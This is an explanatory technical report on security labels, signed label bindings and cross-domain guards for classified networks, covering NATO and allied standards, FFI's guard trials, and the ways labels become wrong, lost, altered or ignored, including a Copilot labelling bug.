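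An HMAC proves less than a signature about who wrote a policy, because the same key both creates and checks an HMAC. A recipient who has lawfully received the plan's data key could write a more permissive policy and compute a matching HMAC. The check therefore proves that whoever wrote the policy knew the data key, but doesn't identify the writer.

Signed assertions can identify who labelled a file. pflynn-virtru (2025), another OpenTDF contributor, documented a design for signing and validating assertions with keys held in smart cards, cloud key services or hardware security modules, devices built to keep private keys from being copied. Assertions are optional in OpenTDF, so an organisation that needs to know who labelled a file has to require them.

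| | What is signed or authenticated | What is encrypted | Where the policy sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4778 | data, label and binding, if the author adds a signature | nothing | the label names the policy, and a separate file holds its rules |
| IC-TDF | assertions and payload, if the producer signs them | the payload, if the producer chooses | markings and access conditions are in assertions inside the wrapper |
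| ZTDF, as OpenTDF implements it | the policy, with an HMAC; assertions, if the author adds and signs them | the payload | in the manifest, next to the payload |

A guard can read the policy in an OpenTDF manifest, but it can't compare the policy with the encrypted contents unless the key server gives it the data key. An operator who wants the guard to inspect outgoing files must either give it access to keys or place it where files are not yet encrypted.

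### Where the standards stood in 2025 and 2026

STANAG 4778 is the most settled of these formats. NATO's catalogue lists its first version as promulgated (formally issued), and NATO's technical profile for Federated Mission Networking includes both STANAG 4778 and the label standard.

ODNI last publicly released the document exploitation specification, which relies on IC-TDF, in November 2021. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting national security systems, has issued more recent guidance. In January 2026, it released the first two phases of its guidelines for zero-trust security in the defence department. The section on data, *Data Pillar*, recommends, but does not require, procedures for checking that tags are authentic and that nobody has tampered with them. Virtru's *Trusted Data Format Highlighted as Interoperability Standard in NSA Zero Trust Implementation*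 (2026) reports that the guidance refers to both IC-TDF and ZTDF.

The Five Eyes countries have their own publication, ACP 240, sponsored by their joint communications board. Virtru (2025), which sells software that supports ACP 240, announced that these countries and other allies had adopted it. The company described ZTDF as theLCore of ACP 240. AFCEA's *What the J6 Wants You To Know* reports that in June 2026 Jenniffer Minks of the US Joint Staff urged defence suppliers to study ACP 240, calling it one of the most important standards for industry.

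Until recently, ACP 240 and the NATO standards were diverging. Kille (2026), in *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards*, reports that an amendment early in the year brought ACP 240 fully into line with NATO on labelling and basic access control. Alignment on encryption is less advanced, and a shared plan that includes a specification for a key access service was still in development after a joint meeting in May. On Kille's evidence, a supplier in 2026 could build to a common allied label, but not yet to a common method for giving one ally's users the keys to another's files.

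### What a valid binding proves

When a signed binding passes every check, the recipient knows that a particular key holder asserted this label for these exact bytes (or, with XML, this exact content). Isode says this shows that the label is "correctly associated with the data", where "correctly" can only mean that the signer made that association.

The signature does not prove that the label is still current. Suppose the officer signs a supply list as RESTRICTED in March, learns in April that it reveals the date of an attack, and signs it again as SECRET. The list hasn't changed, so both bindings are valid. Someone who kept the March binding can present it to the guard, and every hash and signature check will pass. Haakseth's open question of how to ensure a unique binding applies here. The guard needs a way to detect that the March label is out of date, such as a register of current labels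 or expiry dates on labels.

The binding also does not prove that the label is true. The mislabelled position report with the secret annex would pass every check, although its signature would help investigators find out whose key was used to sign it.

Finally, the signature does not prove that the signing computer was uncompromised. Malware on the officer's computer could show her the menu and, when she clicks "sign", submit the hash of the war plan with a RESTRICTED label. Her key would produce a genuine signature for a pairing she never saw. If she signs on an ordinary desktop computer, a guard can be sure that her key signed the label, but not that she approved it. Haakseth suggested that signing would probably need an application that guarantees "What You See Is What You Sign".

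## How does a guard decide, step by step?

Before a guard releases a message, it checks the signature and compares the labels with its release policy. If only part of the message may leave, the guard can remove the rest. The prototype FFI tested in 2011 is a useful example because Haakseth documented each check and the problems the researchers ran into.

The guard stood between a Mission Secret network and a Mission Restricted one. Software on the soldiers' restricted network regularly requested the latest tracks, which are reports of where a vehicle, soldier or aircraft is. A service on the secret network collected the tracks it had, labelled each one, signed the whole reply and sent it back through the guard.

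The guard was a research tool that FFI had developed through a series of exercises since 2006 to test the draft NATO standards for labels and bindings. FFI built it by adding checks to TCPMon, an open-source program for watching network messages. The guard never went through certification, which Haakseth considers infeasible because of how it was built.

### The checks, in order

A message from the secret side passes through a signature checker and a label checker, and sometimes through a sanitiser, which removes the parts that are not allowed to leave.

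| Component | Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Does the message have a digital signature? | stop |
| Signature checker | Does the signature verify? | stop |
| Signature checker | Is the certificate valid, neither expired nor revoked? | stop (this check was off in 2011) |
| Label checker | Does the message have a label? | stop |
| Label checker | Is the label valid? | stop |
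| Label checker | Do all the labels permit release? | stop if none do, sanitise if some do |
| Sanitiser | Is the message still usable after the cuts? | stop |

Each time the guard stops a message, it also generates an error message.

The guard decides whether a label permits release by comparing that label's policy and level with those of the operator's label. It would also have to compare any categories, but the 2011 messages had none, so the trial tested only levels.

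Haakseth's sample reply, which contains three tracks, has numbers for levels. If the operator's label is at level 2, the label checker gets these results:

| Part of the message | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outer message | 1 | may leave |
| Track 331-A1 | 1 | may leave |
| Track 331-A2 | 2 | may leave |
| Track 331-A3 | 3 | may not leave |

Some labels pass and one fails, so the message goes to the sanitiser. The sanitiser deletes track 331-A3 and its label, and the guard sends the rest. If the operator's label were at level 3, every label would pass and the guard would release the whole message.

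The guard does not apply these checks to traffic from the restricted network. Such traffic can contain an attack, but the researchers left attacks out of their scope. A request from a program on the secret side to the restricted side does need a label, like any other outgoing message, because it can also contain information. For example, the NATO format for tracks lets a program limit a request to units in a particular area. If headquarters requested all units near one village, the request could reveal where headquarters plans to operate. The trial avoided this problem because all requests came from the restricted side.

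### Five tracks on one side, four on the other

FFI ran the demonstration in a laboratory in the spring of 2011. At one point, the map on the secret side showed five tracks: a vehicle, three soldiers on foot and a drone overhead. The drone's track was labeled Mission Secret. The guard removed that track and released the other four, so the map on the restricted side showed only the vehicle and the soldiers.

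The demonstration showed that the guard could filter a real message format by label and leave a reply that the receiving software could still use. Haakseth reports no attempt to get a secret track past the guard, so the trial provides little evidence about how the guard would perform against an attacker.

The systems that produced the tracks either couldn't label them or gave the researchers only limited access, so the service used a simple rule. It labelled tracks from a chosen set of systems Mission Secret and all others Mission Restricted. This was enough to test the guard, but it would be dangerous in operation. If somebody connected a new source of secret tracks and forgot to add it to the chosen set, its tracks would get the lower label and the guard would release them. Making Mission Secret the default would block the new tracks until somebody had considered them.

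### Data without a label

Haakseth warns that a guard must not assume unlabelled data is unclassified. The security policy has to specify what happens to it, and the prototype stopped any message without a label.

A message can also be partly labelled. In the sample reply, the tracks sit inside an outer structure that can hold its own text. If only the tracks had labels, a malicious program could write a secret in an attribute (a named value attached to an XML element) of the outer structure, where no label would apply to it. The FFI design therefore gives the outer message its own label. A guard can stop the whole message if that label is missing.

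Haakseth's claim that this label prevents leaks through the outer structure seems too strong. The service labeled the outer message Mission Unclassified by default. If malware had added a secret attribute before the service signed the message, the secret would have gone out under a valid signature and an unclassified label. The outer label ensures that a label covers every part of the message, but finding an attribute that should not be there requires checking the message's format.

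Even when every track is secret, the outer label passes the label check, so the guard sanitises the message instead of stopping it, and the restricted side receives a reply with no tracks.

### Why the highest marking is the wrong one for the outer message

An XML message is a tree, in which each element can contain other elements. Deleting an element also deletes everything inside it. Suppose a patrol report, with invented contents, has these labels:

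```
patrol         RESTRICTED
  route        RESTRICTED
  weather      UNCLASSIFIED
```

A guard that may release only unclassified data has to delete the patrol element, including the weather data inside it. If the guard kept the weather data but removed the element around it, the result might not be valid XML or might break the rules of the message format. For the guard to release the weather data, the format's designer would have to put it outside the patrol element.

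Roll-up, which gives a document the highest level of its parts, fails here for the same reason. It would have labelled the outer message of the trial's reply Mission Secret because of the drone. The guard would then have removed the outer message and all five tracks, including the four it could have released.

Unlike a banner line, the outer label in the FFI design therefore covers only the parts of the message that have no label of their own. A mail gateway that treated it as a banner would read "Mission Unclassified" and send the entire reply, including the part about the drone, to an unclassified network, so all the software that handles a message must use the same convention.

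Haakseth makes an exception for two unclassified elements that reveal something restricted when they appear together. The element that contains them then needs the higher label, so a guard with an unclassified release policy will delete both, although either could have been released alone.

### What a deletion reveals and breaks

When the sanitiser removes a track, it also deletes the track's label. If the label stayed, people on the restricted network could infer that the secret side was withholding a track, and something about what kind of data it was.

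Other traces can reveal the same thing. The tracks in Haakseth's sample have the identifiers BodyElem-1, BodyElem-2 and BodyElem-3, and BodyElem-1 is the most sensitive. If the guard removes it, the recipient sees a message that starts at BodyElem-2 and can guess that something is missing. To prevent this, the guard would have to renumber the remaining tracks, or the service would have to use identifiers with no visible sequence.

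A deletion also breaks the signature, because one signature covers the entire message. The guard then has three options:

- **Drop the message.** No unsigned data leaves, but the soldiers lose the four tracks they are allowed to see.
- **Sign the new message itself.** Recipients can check that nobody has changed it since it left the guard. They then have to trust the guard's key in place of the original signer's, and a thief who stole that key could forge messages from the guard.
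- **Send it unsigned.** The data arrives, but recipients cannot verify where it came from or whether its labels are the original ones.

FFI chose to send the message unsigned. The two networks had no arrangement for recognising each other's certificates, so the restricted side could not have verified the signature. In a longer chain, the next guard would reject the unsigned message if it also required signatures.

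The guard would not need to edit messages if each one contained data of only one level, an alternative that Haakseth mentions but does not work out. The service would send the drone's track in one message and the other four tracks in another. The guard would stop the first and release the second with its signature intact. The drawback is that the service would have to sort its data by level before sending it.

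Sanitising fails if the guard has to delete an element that the message format requires. The remaining message is then invalid, so the guard blocks it, even if everything else in it could be released.

### Making sure that no check is skipped

The order of the checks matters only if a message cannot bypass them. The 2011 prototype added its checks to an ordinary program, so a flaw in that program might have let a message through without a label check.

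An assured pipeline prevents this by splitting the guard into separate processes. The operating system lets each process receive data only from the one before it and send data only to the one after it. Heckman, Schell and Reed, in *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, describe a design of this kind:

1. A process on the high side puts the incoming message in a queue.
2. A second process moves the message from the queue to a buffer. Processes outside the guard cannot write there.
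3. A downgrade process reads the buffer, removes sensitive content and writes the result to a buffer on the low side.
4. A fourth process moves the result to an outgoing queue, where the recipient can collect it.

The designers can add a signature check before the downgrade process or a virus scan after it. A message still has to pass through every step, because no process has permission to send it past the next one.

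Logging can let data bypass a guard's filters. The blog post *Security Anti-Pattern* describes guards for incoming data in which a logging and monitoring program exchanges data with every filter and delivers its logs to the high side. Data can then pass through the logging program and skip the remaining filters. The post recommends splitting the program into smaller parts and sending the logs through the same filters as the data.

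The blog post and the paper disagree about which operating system can enforce a pipeline. According to the post, the Bell-LaPadula rules cannot do so, and a process that sends data from high to low must be exempt from them anyway. SELinux, an extension of Linux in which an administrator can specify exactly which process may write to which, is a better choice in the post's view. Heckman and colleagues reply that SELinux is a weak foundation for a guard, and they cite the NSA's own warning that it was only meant to demonstrate such controls. Their design keeps the Bell-LaPadula rules for secrecy and adds a second set of labels for integrity, which control who may write to each queue and buffer. This answers the objection that filters could be skipped. But the process that sends data from high to low is still an exception to the secrecy rules, and Heckman and colleagues accept that an evaluator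 has to examine it separately. An operating system can ensure that the label checker runs, but not that it compares the labels correctly.

### Assurance levels, and the guards that followed

The usual scale for confidence in a security product comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating such products. The scale has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, each requiring more rigorous evidence about the product's design and testing than the one before. The level measures how closely evaluators examined the product's security claims, so a buyer still has to read those claims.

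How much assurance a guard needs depends on what it connects. Haakseth notes that a link between two unclassified networks needs less than one between an unclassified and a secret network. According to FFI (2013), NATO policy sets fairly strong requirements when the domains differ in classification level, such as Secret and Restricted. FFI (2009) expected that highly classified systems connected to internet servers would require EAL6 or EAL7, which no general-purpose operating system had reached at the time.

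NATO's own guard was designed for a less demanding task than FFI's. *Designing medium assurance XML-labelling guards for NATO* (Wrona, Oudkerk and Hallingstad, 2010) describes the security model for a guard between NATO Secret and Mission Secret systems. Like FFI's prototype, it uses XML labels to automate the exchange, but it connects two networks at the secret level. A mistaken release could still give NATO information to a mission partner outside the alliance, but it would not put secret data on soldiers' easily lost equipment. Medium assurance is therefore easier to justify here than on a link from Secret to Restricted.

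After the 2011 trial, FFI planned a guard that would have much the same functions and could reach EAL5. It intended to use the MILS architecture, in which a small kernel keeps the parts of a system separate and controls how they communicate. *A high assurance cross-domain guard for use in Service-Oriented Architectures* (Haakseth, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2015) presented a prototype that was designed to pass an EAL5 evaluation and was flexible enough for various applications.

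Heckman and colleagues argue that MILS spreads enforcement of the security policy across the whole system, which can make certification difficult and risky. They also claim, based on what they call a cursory examination, that most guards on a US government list of approved products in 2012 ran on low-assurance platforms. They work for a company that offers a competing platform. The NSA had given the company's operating system the highest rating in an older US scheme, but that evaluation covered only applications that work at a single security level, and a guard's downgrade process has to work at two.

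FFI later extended the approach to chat, which had become popular for informal messages. *Cross-domain communication using an XMPP chat guard* (Haakseth, Brønstad and colleagues, 2017) describes a guard that Thales Norway built with FFI. It reused the security-critical components of an earlier mail guard and the guard for XML messages, so that evaluators would have less new material to examine. Tests suggested that the prototype might be too strict, because it stopped messages that users needed. The team designed this guard for EAL5 too.

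Thales Norway later obtained a certificate for a lower level. In 2022, Norway's certification authority for IT security certified version 1.1.3 of the company's TNOR Guard at EAL4 with two additions (SERTIT, 2022). One covers how the company corrects flaws, and the other is a more demanding search for vulnerabilities, which the Common Criteria normally require only from EAL5. The product comes in versions for military messages, email, chat and XML. The last three match the types of guard that Thales had been developing, partly with FFI. The certificate expires in May 2027.

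| Guard | Purpose | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| FFI prototype, 2011 | tracks from Mission Secret to Mission Restricted | low, never certified |
| NATO XML-labelling guard, 2010 | exchange between NATO Secret and Mission Secret | designed for medium assurance |
| FFI guard, 2015 | various applications that exchange messages | designed to pass EAL5 |
| FFI and Thales chat guard, 2017 | chat between domains | designed for EAL5 |
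| TNOR Guard 1.1.3, 2022 | military messages, email, chat and XML | certified at EAL4 with additions |

### Guards that check the format instead

Some guards ignore labels and release only messages that fit a fixed format. They don't depend on anyone labelling the data correctly, so they can be used with high-side systems that cannot produce labels, like many in the 2011 trial. A strict format also leaves malware less room to hide stolen text.

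A format check can miss secret data because secret and unclassified data can have the same format. In the FFI trial, a format check would have accepted all five tracks, because the drone's track was as well formed as a soldier's. To block the drone's track, the operator would have needed a rule about a particular field, such as one that blocks every track whose symbol stands for an aircraft. That rule would also have blocked the tracks of aircraft whose positions were not secret.

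Newer products give the operator some control over what may pass. Isode's *XMPP Application Profile for use with XML Guard* (2025) starts with a schema, a formal description of the permitted messages, that is broad enough for modern chat software to work normally. The operator then adds rules to block some of what the schema permits. At its narrowest, the service allows only messages between two people or only group chat. The operator therefore faces the same trade-off between protection and usefulness as FFI did with its chat guard.

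Even messages in a permitted format can leak information through their timing or sequence. If malware can choose between two harmless messages, each choice sends one bit to an accomplice on the low side. The guard described in Isode's *Boundary Guards* can limit the rate at which messages pass. With a limit of one message per second, these choices could leak at most 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes. The limit also makes it easier for an attacker to block legitimate traffic by using up the allowance.

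The same product can check NATO labels, so an operator can combine the two methods. In the FFI trial, the label check would have removed the drone's track, and the schema check could have rejected an unexpected attribute in the outer message.

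## How do wrong, missing and altered labels defeat release control?

A label can fail to stop a release in five ways. The author may have chosen the wrong label. The file may have lost its label. An attacker may have changed the label or moved it to other data. The label may fit the visible text while the file contains hidden data that is more sensitive. The release software may fail to enforce a correct label.

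| Failure | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | an officer marks a secret paragraph RESTRICTED | a comparison of the text with the classification guide |
| Lost | she pastes the paragraph into a new, unlabelled document | a guard that blocks unlabelled data |
| Changed or moved | malware puts the canteen menu's label on the war plan | a signature over data, label and link, if the guard reads exactly what the signature covers |
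| True only of the visible content | a deleted secret sentence survives in the file's editing history | an inspection of every part of the file |
| Correct but ignored | a program opens the file without checking its label | tests of the program with labelled samples |

### Wrong from the start

The guard's checks on a label cannot detect that the author chose the wrong one. The best public evidence of how often authors do this comes from audits of US classified documents. The auditors examined markings meant mainly for human readers, so their results are only indirect evidence of how often the labels a guard would receive are wrong.

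The Information Security Oversight Office oversees classification across the executive branch. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers inspections of five agencies, which found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents reviewed. Most often, a document cited "multiple sources" but did not list them. Other faults were in the block of text that states who classified a document, on what basis and for how long. The inspectors also check whether the classification level is too high or too low, but the report has no separate figure for either.

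Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, collected a larger sample under the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. Thirteen of them published evaluations in 2013 and 2016, which together covered 3,797 documents and emails, according to a summary by their joint council (CIGIE, 2019).

| Department and year | Sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | 220 documents | discrepancies in 70%; 23 documents misclassified or overclassified |
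| Energy, 2013 | 231 documents and emails | errors in 65% of the documents, including some levels that were too high or too low |
| Energy, 2016 | 232 documents | 153 marking errors; 17 documents overclassified; none underclassified |
| Transportation, 2016 | 70 documents | marking errors in 47; 9 cases of over- or underclassification |
| Treasury, 2016 | 108 classification decisions | at least one error in 97 |

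Defense improved slightly, to 63%, in 2016. Health and Human Services was an exception in 2013, when 27 of its 30 sampled documents met every requirement.

These percentages are a poor measure of leaks because they combine errors that affect a guard differently. A missing source list has no effect, since the guard doesn't use it to decide. A strict guard blocks a file whose label breaks a formatting rule. Overclassification also makes the guard block a file it could have released. Only underclassification, if it includes missing restrictions as well as levels that are too low, makes the guard release a file it should have kept. A document marked SECRET without its NOFORN restriction has the right level, but a guard may still send it to a foreign ally. An auditor might count that omission as a marking error, together with missing source lists.

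When auditors assessed the classification level separately from the rest of the marking, they found fewer problems with the level. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, a 2006 review by Congress's auditors, found at least one marking error in 92 of 111 Pentagon documents but questioned the classification decision itself in only 29. GAO's sample was not designed to be generalised to the whole department. The CIA's *FY 2015 Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data Report*, which covered 2,614 documents, described portion marking as a great shortcoming but found that authors tended to choose the right level for the right reasons. However, the CIA was inspecting itself.

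Energy's 2016 result is the most direct evidence on underclassification. Finding no cases in 232 documents does not show that the rate is zero. If the documents were a random sample and the true rate were p, the chance of finding no case would be

(1 − p)²³².

This falls to 5% when p is about 1.3%, so the result is compatible with anything up to roughly one underclassified document in 78.

People have reasons to classify information too highly. Justice Department officials told their inspector general that when in doubt they would most likely classify, to avoid releasing something by accident, and some noted that overclassifying had no consequences. A guard could weaken this habit. Overclassifying a report today may inconvenience its readers, but on a network with a guard, the guard would block the report's release. An author in a hurry would then have a reason to choose a lower label, and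 none of these audits measured labelling under that pressure.

Some labeling errors begin before anyone marks a document. The Information Security Oversight Office found deficiencies in eight of the nine classification guides it examined. Two did not state the classification level for each item of information. At another agency, the guide met the requirements, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. In the 2013 Defense evaluation, 60% of 129 people who mark documents had seen similar information classified at different levels, so an auditor can't always tell which label is wrong.

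### What marking audits cannot measure

The auditors mostly sampled documents marked as classified. Those samples could include a TOP SECRET document marked SECRET, but not a secret document marked UNCLASSIFIED. The second error is the one most likely to get a file past a guard to an unclassified network.

A guard releases only documents with low labels, so its error rate should be measured over those documents rather than the whole network. Suppose a secret network holds 9,500 documents marked SECRET and 500 marked RESTRICTED, and 10 of the RESTRICTED documents should be marked SECRET. An auditor who sampled the whole network would estimate an underclassification rate of about 0.1%, but the rate among the documents a guard could release as RESTRICTED is 2%.

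An audit of honest mistakes also doesn't measure deliberate mislabeling. The Information Security Oversight Office aims to review about 1% of the documents an agency reports marking on the basis of existing classified material. If an insider put a false label on one of them, a random check of that size would have about a 99% chance of missing it, and the review might come months after the release.

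Auditors also tend to check whether authors followed the rules, but not whether the rules protect the right things. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objects to the 2013 Defense evaluation on these grounds. It accepts the finding about faulty markings but considers it beside the point, because the inspector general treated classification as a matter of procedure and did not ask what gets classified and why. A guard faces the equivalent problem when a classification guide sets too low a level. Every label that follows the guide would pass an audit, and the guard would release the information each time.

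ExecutiveGov reports that a US defence agency recorded 815 security violations at contractors in fiscal year 2025, and that nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system. These figures don't show how many spills wrong labels caused, because a spill can also happen when somebody types a secret into an ordinary email or plugs a drive into the wrong computer.

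### Lost in copying, conversion and export

How a label gets lost depends on where it is stored. If it is in a field of the file format, a program that converts the file has to copy the label to an equivalent field in the new format, but some converters copy only the text and layout. If the label is in a separate file, anyone who copies only the data leaves the label behind. A wrapper keeps the label and data together until someone extracts the data to open it in an ordinary program.

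Copying part of a document can defeat all three arrangements. When the officer pastes a paragraph into a new email, the clipboard usually carries the words and their fonts but not the original document's security label. A screenshot keeps only the pixels. A database export also loses the labels if they are in a separate column and the query doesn't include it.

Published measurements of label loss come from the labelling of images and video. Content Credentials are signed metadata about how a media file was made, including whether an AI system generated it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard, which binds the metadata to the file cryptographically. The signature can reveal changes to the metadata but can't prevent its removal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the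 credentials.

Washington Post reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Several of the companies, including Google and Meta, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the Content Credentials standard.

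Larger tests have measured whether platforms tell users that content is AI-generated. In 2025 Indicator, an online publication, published 516 posts with AI-generated content on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. In a second test with more than 200 images and videos, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the best two platforms labelled 67%, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These figures do not give a rate of metadata loss, because a platform can read the credentials and still show no label. In the second test, images from Meta's own AI tool also seemed never to have had credentials, so someone who receives a file without a label cannot tell whether the label was lost or never existed.

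Classified networks need not lose labels this often. Social media companies rewrite uploaded files for their own purposes, but a defence ministry can choose software that preserves labels. Even social media sites vary. The IPTC, the press industry's metadata body, tested 15 of them in 2013 and 2016, and its *Photo Metadata Research* concludes from the differences that a workflow can preserve metadata. The Post's result is better read as evidence that a label can disappear at any step whose designers had no reason to keep it.

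It is sometimes possible to recover a lost label. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a method for images with three parts:

1. An invisible watermark in the image holds a short identifier.
2. A ledger, or shared register, links the identifier to the address of the signed metadata.
3. The metadata includes a fingerprint of the original image, which software compares with the image at hand.

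The comparison is needed because an attacker can copy a watermark from one image to another, just as malware can copy the canteen menu's label to the war plan. An ordinary hash would not work as the fingerprint, because re-encoding an image changes its hash even when the image looks the same. But a fingerprint that tolerates small changes also tolerates some made by an attacker, and the paper warns that a fingerprint stored in the open could help an attacker craft an image that passes the comparison. The method also needs data with room for a watermark, which a short message or a list of coordinates may not have.

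If a guard blocks unlabelled data, a lost label only delays release. But the data can leak if another program adds a new label before the file reaches the guard. Suppose the officer's email program marks every new message UNCLASSIFIED unless she changes the setting. Her pasted paragraph then arrives with a valid and possibly signed label, and the guard cannot detect that the text once had a different one.

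### Changed, moved or wrapped

A signature over the data, the label and the link between them exposes most tampering. An attacker can get around it by removing the label and signature, attaching a new label and signing the result. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists this attack for Content Credentials, where someone strips the genuine credentials, manipulates the content and signs it again. The new signature is valid, so a guard can reject the forgery only if it also checks whether the signer is authorized to assign that label.

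An XML signature wrapping attack leaves the original signature in place. One component of the receiving software checks the signature and another acts on the message. If the two components locate their data differently, an attacker can arrange the message so that each reads a different part of it.

Here is a simplified message in which the signature covers the label and the plan, and refers to each by an identifier:

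```
message
  label        id=L1   SECRET
  plan         id=D1
  signature    covers L1 and D1
```

The attacker moves the signed label to a part of the message that the guard doesn't use, and puts a new label in its old position:

```
message
  label        id=L2   RESTRICTED
  plan         id=D1
  extra
    label      id=L1   SECRET
  signature    covers L1 and D1
```

The signature checker finds L1 and D1 unchanged and reports a valid signature. The label checker reads the first label in the message, which is now RESTRICTED, and releases the plan. The attacker did not need to steal a key or break any cryptography.

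The published tests concern login software, which uses such messages to state who a user is. In 2012, Somorovsky, Schwenk and colleagues analysed 14 major implementations of SAML, an XML language for these statements, and found critical wrapping vulnerabilities in 11, including products from Salesforce and IBM. They also built a tool that searches for the flaw automatically, which found a new variant of the attack. The weakness has kept recurring. Carion's *Ruby-SAML pwned by XML signature wrapping attacks* describes a September 2024 case in which an attacker could log in as any user of an affected system. GitLab was among those exposed.

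FFI's prototype guard for XML messages had the same division of labour, with one component checking the signature and another checking the labels. In Haakseth's sample, the signature covered the whole message, so the extra element would change the hash and the version of the attack shown here would fail. But a signature can't cover itself, so the signature element is left out. XML allows additional content inside that element, and a label checker that searched the entire message might find a false label there.

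The fix is to let the label checker see only what the signature checker has verified. After checking the signature, the signature checker builds a new message from the verified parts and passes on only that message. In the example, this would remove the RESTRICTED label before the guard made its decision. The guard can also reject any message with two labels where the format allows only one.

The first component should pass on its own reading of the message, not the original text. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* presents attacks on Ruby and PHP software that exploit inconsistencies between parsers, the programs that turn XML text into a structure other software can use. These attacks bypass the signature check entirely while the application still receives a valid document. If the label checker parses the text again with a different parser, it might find a label that the signature checker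 did not.

### Correct for what the reader sees

An author chooses a label after looking at a document on a screen, but the file may contain more than the screen shows. A word processor can keep deleted sentences in the editing history. A chart in a presentation may include the spreadsheet behind it, and a cropped photograph can retain the cropped-out part. If an author draws a black box over a name in a PDF, the text is often still underneath.

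Email often causes the same problem. A reply to a secret message may add only the word "Agreed" but still include the whole earlier conversation. In 2013, the Treasury's inspector general suggested that some emails had incomplete markings because employees did not realise that replying or forwarding was a classification decision.

Signing doesn't expose hidden content. The signature covers the whole file, so it protects a deleted sentence still in the file against tampering just as it protects the visible text. Roll-up doesn't help either, because it combines the markings of the portions, and nobody marks a sentence they believe they have deleted.

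Hidden content can also enter a file after signing if the signature doesn't cover the whole file, as is the case with C2PA signatures. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA standard lets a signer define an "exclusion range", and software that follows the standard detects changes only outside that range. The paper argues that a provenance system should detect a change to any bit of the file, including metadata unrelated to C2PA. A guard that relied on a signature with an exclusion range could release content that somebody had added there after signing.

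One remedy is to convert the document before release into a format with few places to hide anything, such as a plain image of each page. The recipient gets only what a reader would see, but can't search or edit the text. The conversion also breaks the signature and may remove the label, so the converter has to attach a new label and sign the result. The guard has to rely on the converter to do this correctly. Another remedy is to show the author everything she is about to sign, which requires a display that malware cannot manipulate.

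### Correct but ignored

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant, can answer questions using an employee's emails and documents. An organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that bars Copilot from using emails with that label. In early 2026, Copilot summarised some of these emails anyway. According to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, the fault was detected on 21 January and repairs began in early February.

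Microsoft told administrators that labelled emails were "being incorrectly processed", according to a notice quoted on its support forum in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot* (Banerjee, 2026). The company attributed the fault to an error in its code. In a statement that DIGIT published, it maintained that its access controls had remained intact. The affected emails were in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of the users who had written them. On this account, Copilot did not show anyone a message that they could not already open, so the case is milder than a leak from one network to another. But the emails were correctly labelled, and the software still did not apply the rule that the organisations had set.

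None of the checks on a label would have revealed this fault, because every label was in order. To detect it, an administrator would have had to put a labelled email in a mailbox and ask Copilot about it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, so a test with an email in the inbox would have missed the fault. A test of a guard likewise has to cover every route by which data can reach it, and somebody has to repeat the test after each software update.

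Microsoft has since notified customers that users will see a message when a policy keeps content from Copilot. The message will help users understand why an answer is incomplete. Its absence is less informative, because no message would appear if there was nothing to block, and probably none would appear if Copilot failed to block something.

When a single program both reads the data and decides whether it may, nothing can protect the data from changes to that program's code. A volunteer moderator who answered Banerjee wrote this about data in general, but if a second control runs in separate software, both must fail before anything gets out. Encryption can provide that second control. If Copilot had needed a key from a server that did its own label check, as OpenTDF's key access server does, the faulty code would have received only encrypted text.

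## How can a label be assigned so that a guard may trust it?

A label can be wrong even if a signature authenticates it. In their 2015 report for FFI, Nordbotten and colleagues name content and origin as two grounds for deciding how sensitive a piece of data is.

A label can be based on the data's content, which a person or a program examines directly, or on its origin, meaning where the data came from and what information was available there. For example, if a computer has only ever held restricted information, a report that it compiles from its files cannot contain secret information, and nobody has to read the report to know this.

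The network or computer a document comes from gives an upper limit for its label, but that limit may be far too high. A canteen menu written on a secret network gets the label SECRET because the network also holds war plans. The limit can also be too low, because somebody may type a secret from memory into a restricted computer, or several restricted facts may reveal something secret when they appear together.

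### Modules that hold only one level

Gjertsen based much of FFI's 2013 concept for trusted marking on where information originates. He proposed splitting a large system into smaller modules, some of which handle only one security level. Software can then automatically mark everything that leaves a restricted module as RESTRICTED.

Single-level modules would have helped in FFI's 2011 trial, where the labelling service would have given tracks from a secret source the lower label if that source had been forgotten. The soldiers' positions could have gone to a restricted module and the drone's position to a secret one. The restricted module could not then have released the drone's track by mistake, because it would never have received that track.

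This works only if nothing above RESTRICTED enters the restricted module, so the designers must tightly control every connection to it. A diode can be part of that control. A separate component must also verify that each mark matches the module's level. Otherwise, faulty software in the secret module could mark its own output RESTRICTED.

That component needs high assurance, but most of the software in a single-level module doesn't. Malware in the restricted module could falsify the soldiers' positions, but it couldn't steal secret data because the module contains none.

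A single-level module may also send data straight to a system-high network in the same domain, with or without a label, as long as the data is no more sensitive than the network allows. Labelling the data first is worthwhile because any automatic label on a secret network has to be SECRET, even for a position report that is only RESTRICTED. If the module has already attached a signed RESTRICTED label, the report can later leave the network.

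| Where the data comes from | Label | Who or what assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| a module that handles only RESTRICTED data | RESTRICTED | software |
| a system-high SECRET network, by default | SECRET | software |
| the same network, when the data is less sensitive | a lower level | a person, using a trusted component |
| a signed object stored on that network | the label it already has | nobody, unless the object changes |

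### What you see is what you mark

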